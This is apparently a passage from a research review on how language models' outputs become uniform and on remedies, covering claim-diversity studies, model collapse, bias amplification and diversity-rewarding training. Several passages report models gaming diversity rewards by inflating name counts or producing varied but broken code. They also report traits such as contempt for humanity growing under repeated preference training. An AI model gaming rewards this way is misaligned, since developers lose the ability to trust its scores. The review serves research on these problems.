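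Researchers can also infer which outcomes a model ranks highest by having it choose repeatedly between alternatives. Parikh reports that when the Center for AI Safety did this, different models produced nearly identical rankings.

Researchers can study cultural range by checking which groups a model mentions or leaves out. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) had two older models list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian appeared 508 times and sign languages only once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian.

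### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counts the claims in 1.7 million answers and calls their variety epistemic diversity. Hodel and West used the same phrase for the number of separately trained models in a group.

The study covered 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, and most of the others were historical events or public figures from 12 countries.

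A Llama model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and other software grouped claims that implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims, the entropy-based measure described earlier. A varied source takes more samples to exhaust than a repetitive one, so they also estimated how much of each model's variety they had captured and trimmed the samples to the same level of coverage.

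Newer models made more varied claims in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But all 27 models were less varied than the first 40 pages of a Google search on the same topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample captured less of the variety available on the web.

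Retrieval, which gives a model relevant passages from web pages before it answers, raised the typical effective number from about 940 to 1,600. The gain was larger for countries with more varied search results (correlation 0.73). It may also depend on who wrote the pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that answers lose variety when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. The paper also notes that even human-written pages can repeat a model's answers, for example if someone asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them without AI help.

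Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local ones more for none. The prompts were in English, which may have contributed.

The rise with newer releases is evidence against the idea that each generation of models must offer fewer ideas than the last. However, the score covers only one model's claims, so a model could make more claims than its predecessor and still make the same ones as other models of its generation. The comparison with search is also between a single model and pages by many authors.

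False claims also count toward the score. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to the larger models' greater tendency to memorize. Smaller models also tend to make more factual mistakes, so some of their extra variety may come from false claims.

### Opinions and values

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), an early study of models' opinions, used 15 Pew Research Center polls to compare models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. It found that the models' answers resembled those of only a narrow part of the population. Developers have since replaced those models, and later studies cover more countries.

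*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave questionnaires about morality and values to 20 models from American and Chinese companies. Models from both countries answered more like American participants than like Chinese participants. On one questionnaire, Chinese participants also answered slightly more like Americans than like one another, but the tendency was much stronger in the models. Distillation from American models could produce this result, but so could training on the same English-language web pages.

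In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answered World Values Survey questions as a "typical person." Their answers matched the values of Catholic European countries and varied much less than people's answers did.

Models also underestimate how much societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had four models estimate the norms of different societies in 150 everyday scenarios, then compared the estimates with survey results. The spread between societies in GPT-5's estimates was 49% of the spread in the survey results, and the other models did about as badly.

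Using several models doesn't necessarily bring in more perspectives. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that different models largely agree about what is important in a text, but their judgments match human readers' only weakly. The paper warns researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey participants not to treat a population simulated from several models as several populations.

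Agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence of a shared viewpoint than a lack of variety in one model's survey answers, because a single person would also repeat an answer if asked the same question many times. But these results compare models with people at one point in time, so they can't show that the range of opinion is shrinking.

### When agreement means accuracy

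Models sometimes agree because they are right. If ten models give the same boiling point for water, no perspective has been lost. When Vu and colleagues' models trained on one another's text, their performance became more alike partly because each improved at the others' subjects. To show a loss of perspective, researchers therefore need questions that have several defensible answers.

The Decoder gives an example from Peterson's paper in which a user asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy." The answer leaves out other explanations, though it isn't made up.

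Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, count only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning, so errors can't inflate their measure as they can a count of all claims. They tested leading models in two subject areas and found that the models often gave the same few standard answers where many others would have been valid.

Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, and a wider range of answers isn't always better. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that models' values were closest to those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, but noted that many of the shared views support human rights. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar output becomes a problem if it narrows the range of views people encounter, but is not a problem in itself.

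However, accuracy doesn't justify the models' estimates of everyday norms, because the models underestimated how much societies differ.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson's main concern is how public knowledge changes when people rely on AI answers that cover only common ideas. This could happen even if no developer trained models on synthetic text.

Peterson's simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose between traditional research, AI and learning nothing. Research gives them a random draw from the whole curve, while AI gives them a cheaper draw from only the middle. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 draws from either source.

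People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. But people can judge the two methods only by their recent payoffs, and may be slow to notice the change. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge *p* and the truth *q* by the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}$$

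It is 0 when the two curves match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In the standard version, AI draws come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the true curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know. These are the distances after nine generations:

| Price of AI | Distance from the truth |
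|---|---|
| Same as research | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

The 20% discount more than doubles the distance, and the 50% discount more than quadruples it. (Peterson's text gives the second increase as 3.2 times, which doesn't match these figures.)

The result depends heavily on how narrow the AI answers are. If AI leaves out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, roughly 5% of the curve, the effect is minimal. Without the new generations, the tails of public knowledge thin out but don't keep shrinking. People who learn quickly that rare ideas are valuable can also prevent much of the damage by returning to research. The simulation assumes that the public gives every draw equal weight, so common ideas can crowd out rare ones by being numerous.

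Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, and the distances are not forecasts. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that AI answers are becoming less narrow, which would weaken the effect. But asking a chatbot takes seconds, while research in an archive can take days, so the real discount may be far more than 50%.

In a later model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), the damage comes from people making less effort instead of from narrow answers. People add to what their community knows when they work things out for themselves, and they do this less when AI gives them advice suited to their situation. Varied answers alone wouldn't solve that problem. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that collapse in this model depends on how much people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did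 not measure.

### Are minority languages more exposed?

Vanmassenhove argues that minority languages, and languages with many word endings, are likely to suffer most when models train on model-written text. Models favor common forms, and the web contains little text in these languages. As model output is added to the training data, each new model would have fewer examples of rare forms to learn from.

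Vanmassenhove presents the greater risk to minority languages as an assumption. The measured losses come from elsewhere, such as the translation experiments in which the French word *présidentes* disappeared. Vanmassenhove also cites research showing that stereotypes in English text can turn up in a model's output in other languages. Another cited study found that models invent Irish words by giving English ones an Irish spelling, although Irish speakers often do this too.

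The theory of drift supports part of the argument, because chance removes rare words more easily from smaller collections of text. Evidence from released models is less clear. Davey and colleagues found uniformity except in Basque, but some of the smaller models' Basque was incoherent, so the exception doesn't mean that the models preserve the language well.

Vanmassenhove acknowledges writing from a tradition that values linguistic richness and says others might see the same changes as useful standardization. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), another position paper, applies the argument to viewpoints. It predicts that dominant views will become more overrepresented with each generation, and that models will lose language people introduced to change social attitudes.

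### Following viewpoints through repeated retraining

A few experiments have tracked opinions or biases over several generations. They used small models and mostly followed one line of models at a time, so they can't show whether different developers' models would come to share opinions.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained GPT-2 on political news, starting with 1,518 articles split evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. Each generation of the model wrote new versions of the articles, and the next generation trained only on those. A separate model trained on human-written news then classified each article's political leaning.

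After training on the balanced human articles, GPT-2 already wrote right-leaning articles 53.7% of the time. By the sixth generation trained on synthetic text, that share had risen to 67.6%, with left-leaning and center articles making up the rest. When the researchers kept 10% of the human articles in each round, the right-leaning share was about 42% after ten generations. It was about 43% when they kept all earlier data.

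A second experiment began with only centrist human-written articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, and keeping some of the original articles in the training data did not prevent the increase. Because those articles were all centrist, they couldn't introduce other views.

The later percentages are less reliable when the model trained only on its own output, because by the tenth generation its text was largely incoherent. The researchers also had GPT-2 choose the most likely token at every step, a strong form of selection that could exaggerate any existing lean.

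Kovač and colleagues found a different pattern in their experiments with tweets by US senators. They varied the mix of left-wing and right-wing tweets in the human data and followed each mix for 20 generations. A larger model rated the political leaning of the output. Extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The topics remained mostly political, so the increase in neutral tweets was not simply due to a change of topic.

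This is the most direct evidence that retraining can remove the tails of political opinion. But the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the political tests covered only the United States.

Other experiments measured how strong a bias or trait became, not how many views remained. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) retrained models on synthetic biographies and found that associations between gender and occupation generally grew stronger.

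In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity and then retrained them on their own output. When each round of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model, the traits usually persisted or faded. When the models trained on documents instead, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

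Preference training had a stronger effect when each generation inherited the last one's weights. In each round, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and traits often grew to an extreme. This growth mostly stopped when every round restarted from the original model. At first, the models' word choices became less predictable as the traits grew, so a viewpoint can strengthen while its wording becomes more varied.

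## Remedies and how well they work

Developers and users can try to preserve variety through the training data, post-training, prompts, and the amount of text that different companies' models exchange. Data remedies mostly protect quality, while some post-training methods and prompts make a single model's answers more varied. Researchers have hardly tested whether any remedy keeps different companies' models distinct, and most have measured meaning or repetition rather than style.

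### Keeping human text and generating better synthetic text

The simplest remedy is to accumulate data instead of replacing it. This limits error in simple mathematical models, but the training set grows with every generation, and the benefit may depend on that growth. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) retrained two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on limited samples of human and synthetic text. Adding synthetic text from older generations to the latest generation's made almost no difference.

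Human text can also restore only the variety it contains, as the experiment with centrist news articles showed.

Developers can also change how a model generates the text that its successor learns from. Drayson and colleagues compared several sampling methods over nine generations of models, each trained only on the previous one's output. Human text scored 88.8 on their diversity measure, which is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own word sequences.

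| Sampling method | GPT-2, start → generation 9 | SmolLM2, start → generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 92.3 → 86.7 | 87.4 → 47.4 |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |

A temperature of 0.9 changes the probabilities only slightly, but over nine generations it cut the variety score by about 70% in both models. Sampling from SmolLM2's unaltered probabilities preserved nearly all the variety, and a separate score for resemblance to human text fell only from 91 to 84. With GPT-2, the same method produced incoherent text, and the resemblance score fell from 90 to 7. Avoiding low temperatures is easy, but it seems to work only if the model's less likely words still make sense.

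### Giving synthetic text less weight

Developers often don't know which texts in a collection are synthetic. Drayson and colleagues therefore trained a detector on human text and the output of 27 language models. It classified about 95% of test texts correctly when they resembled its training material and 86% when they came from new subject areas and a new model. They then drew training texts at random, with weights that depend on *q<sub>i</sub>*, the detector's estimate of the probability that text *i* is synthetic:

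$$w_i=\frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j(1-q_j)^b}$$

The setting *b* controls how strongly the method favors text that looks human-written. If *b* is 2, a text with a 50% probability of being synthetic gets 25 times the weight of one with a 90% probability.

When half the available text was human and half synthetic, models trained on all of it got worse at predicting human text over nine generations. Models trained on the weighted selection did not get worse, and they outperformed models trained on the human half alone. Extra training may explain part of this advantage, because the weighted selection was 50% larger than the full collection and included repeats.

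The method also preserved some variety in three of the four combinations of model and sampling method. In those three, the diversity score ended 2% to 20% higher than without weighting, and repetition between texts was 2% to 7% lower. In the fourth, GPT-2 with unaltered probabilities, weighting made the texts more alike, but much of the variety it removed came from incoherent text.

This is good evidence that detection can protect quality, at least in small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. It may work less well outside English, where Visokay and colleagues' main detector missed most model-written text. A detector also gives less weight to human writing that resembles a model's, which could make some plain or formulaic human styles rarer.

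Xie and Hu list watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output, among the proposed ways to identify synthetic text. Watermarks can identify text only from models whose developers add them.

### Filtering for quality

A filter can also select synthetic text for its effect on the next model. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated retraining as a random walk, in which each generation's sampling error moves the model a step in a random direction. The researchers train a small neural network to pick examples that bring the next model's estimates closer to those from a trusted set. They say this prevents collapse even when the sample size stays constant. However, their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which requires the samples to keep growing, however slowly. They tested the filter on numbers from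 a bell curve, not on text. No filter can restore a form that is missing from all the candidates.

Selecting for quality can itself remove variety. Suppose a model writes half its answers as lists and half as paragraphs, and people who see one of each choose the list 60% of the time. The next model trains only on the winners from random pairs, so it writes lists 55% of the time. Lists make up 89% of answers after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, although people liked paragraphs almost as much.

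A filter's effect depends on what it selects for, which is evidently why the grammar and usefulness filters described earlier had opposite effects.

### When human curation backfires

If people repeatedly choose the answers that a single model trains on, its output gradually comes to match their preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models also train on each other's output. The simplest reason is that the two models' users have conflicting preferences, and answers chosen to suit one group can end up in the other model's training data.

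Curation can backfire even when editors choose exactly the quality they want. Suppose model A's editors choose answers with a rich vocabulary that also tend to be short. In each round, editing raises A's vocabulary score by 1 point and lowers its length score by 1 point, relative to where A began. A also trains on text from model B, which has learned from A. Suppose this text passes 60% of A's previous loss of length back to A and lowers A's vocabulary score by half a point for each point of length A had lost.

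A's vocabulary is 1 point above its starting level after one round, 0.5 points above after two, and 0.2 above after three. By the fifth round it is below the starting level, and it eventually settles 0.25 points below. The editors selected for vocabulary in every round, but the side effect on length kept returning through model B.

Zhang and colleagues give a general formula for the long-run effect of more curation:

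$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\lambda}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\langle g,\,S\,u\rangle$$

Here *J* is how well model A satisfies its users, and *λ* is the share of curated text in its training data. The vector *u* is the direction in which curated text alone would move the model, *g* is the direction that would most improve *J*, and the matrix *S* represents the feedback between the models. In the example, *u* is (1, −1) for vocabulary and length. Feedback changes it to (−0.25, −2.5), and curation backfires because the vocabulary component has become negative.

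Zhang and colleagues tested this with two image generators, one curated for warm colors and the other for cool ones. They raised the curated share of the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its images match the preference for warm colors more closely when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator, but less closely when more than 30% did.

A test with two copies of a small language model did not show the reversal. One copy summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each copy's score on its own task hardly changed, even when it trained only on the other's output. The experiments measured how well outputs matched preferences, not how varied they were, so they don't show that curation makes models alike.

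### Rewarding diversity in post-training

Because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward variety, newer methods have the model write several answers to a prompt and compare them.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each answer's quality score by a diversity score, so an answer must be both good and different to earn a high reward. The diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, as judged by a separate model. For example, if two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of *bug*, those two score 2/3 for diversity and the other two score 1.

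The researchers compared this with training for quality alone and with DivPO, a method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). DivPO trains a model to favor the most unusual of its good answers, and developers can adjust the balance between quality and diversity. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length:

| Model | Further training | Distinct answers per prompt | Preferred answers |
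|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | Quality × diversity | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The combined reward improved quality more than training for quality alone did. In the smaller model, it mainly prevented a loss of variety, since the number of distinct answers barely changed. Both models had already been trained as assistants before the study and had probably already lost variety, but the study didn't compare them with their base models.

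One example suggests a drawback that the preference scores don't show. A user asked for one store that sells leather wallets and didn't want the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon all four times. The retrained model named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it added reasons every time.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that developers can switch on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions such as "You are role 3." An answer earns a diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. The reward is half the embedding distance to the most similar of the other five answers:

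$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(z_i,z_j)}{2}$$

Using the most similar answer means that five near-copies earn almost nothing, even if the sixth answer is very different.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different answers when asked 100 times for a shade of blue. Afterward it gave 40, and its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by about 10 percentage points. In tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, the embedding distance between answers rose by 156%. The training rewarded a similar distance, so the count of shades is more independent evidence of variety. The extra variety appears only when the instructions include a role number, so most users would still get the standard behavior unless a developer added the roles.

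Without safeguards, a model can earn diversity rewards in useless ways. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a reward for varied names of people, places and other things led a model to more than double the number of names in its stories. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage unusually high or low numbers of names. In *Beyond pass@k* (2026), rewarding varied programs without checking that they worked made the code more varied but caused the success rate to collapse.

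The short-story project is the closest of these to a remedy for stylistic sameness, because it also rewards variety of genre, tone and style. Li and colleagues measured variety of wording but did not reward it. In the smaller Llama model, the share of distinct four-word sequences was already 94% and rose to 96%, so there was little room for improvement.

More variety isn't always better. *Sample What You Say* (2026) distinguishes restoring diversity from reproducing a particular distribution. People name some trees far more often than others, so a model that chose evenly among all trees would give more varied answers than people do, but its answers would be no more like theirs.

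Skipping supervised fine-tuning and preference training, as in the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, preserves more variety but leaves the model much less capable. The amount preserved also depends on the reward. Karouzos and colleagues found that the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the version rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Most of these studies didn't measure whether the retrained models became less like other companies' models. Two developers could each train a model to give more varied answers, and both models could still produce the same range of answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which adjusts a trained model's weights to encourage more creative answers, did measure this. In paragraph-length answers, the adjustment reduced similarity among the same model's answers by 5.5% and between different models' answers by 6.3%. In sentence-length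 answers, the reductions were 2.4% and 3.3%.

### Changing the prompt

The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind study is partly about whether developers must change training at all. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. They found that the answers remained very similar and concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

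Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a poor test, because a reanalysis of the human ratings its inventors collected found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues tested no alternative prompts and offered no evidence that changes to training would work. The post-training studies provide some of that evidence, but mostly for variety within a single model.

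To test prompting as a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording told the model to consider what most language models would write and then write something different. The most effective rewording began, "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés."

| Measure | Plain request | Poet request |
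|---|---|---|
| Directions of variation within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Directions of variation between models | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Directions of variation in all answers | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The most effective rewording produced the shortest answers, so answer length doesn't explain the gain. But the increase in the number of ideas was not statistically significant, and the average distance between models did not increase. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, while the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled. The researchers did not assess the quality of the metaphors.

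Schaeffer and colleagues note that more varied vocabulary and sentence structure could have produced much of the gain without any new ideas. If so, the prompts would be less useful for brainstorming, but they would still make the writing less uniform.

A probe by Parikh shows that asking models for originality can increase variety but still lead many of them to the same new answer. When asked for a fruit, 44 models gave only four different answers. They gave 12 when asked for an unusual fruit, but 44% of the responses were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*.

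Another approach, verbalized sampling, comes from the researchers who described raters' bias toward typical answers. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can help because assistants often describe a range of answers accurately but keep giving the same one when asked to choose.

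Verbalized sampling may help mostly because it asks for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a simple request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 93% of the valid answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Adding probabilities to otherwise similar prompts raised or lowered coverage by at most about 6 percentage points. The questions were simple, so the results may not apply to stories or essays.

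For longer writing, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes sampling a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writing the full answer at the normal temperature. This varies the plan without making every word more random, but it requires two model calls per answer.

Users can try such prompts immediately and with little effort, while only a developer can retrain a closed model. Companies can also add the instructions themselves, so users wouldn't need to know about them. But if every company adds similar instructions, their models may converge on the same new answers.

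### Keeping models different from one another

To keep models distinct, developers could use different human text, limit how much output they take from other companies' models, and avoid sharing suppliers of fine-tuning examples. The network theory described earlier supports keeping links between models weak, and Hodel and West's results suggest that variety among models is beneficial, but nobody appears to have published a test of these measures on commercial models.

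Vu and colleagues found that models can learn useful things from one another, so limiting exchange also has a drawback. A developer might therefore use other models' output for mathematics or code, where answers can be checked, and rely more on its own human sources for stories and essays.

Commercial incentives may work against this. Collecting answers from a strong competitor is probably faster and cheaper than paying people to write them. Most users see one answer at a time and can't tell that thousands of others received something similar. A developer that pays for distinctive text bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to users of every developer's models. Parikh also notes that capability tests don't detect a loss of variety, so a developer can do well on them with very conventional output.

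Other incentives work against convergence. Companies that block distillation to protect their investment also slow the spread of their models' styles, and a distinctive style may attract customers.

Parikh proposes running the same public test on every release, partly to give developers a reason to take notice. But surprisal measures how unusual answers are, not how varied they are, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it to name the same obscure tree every time.
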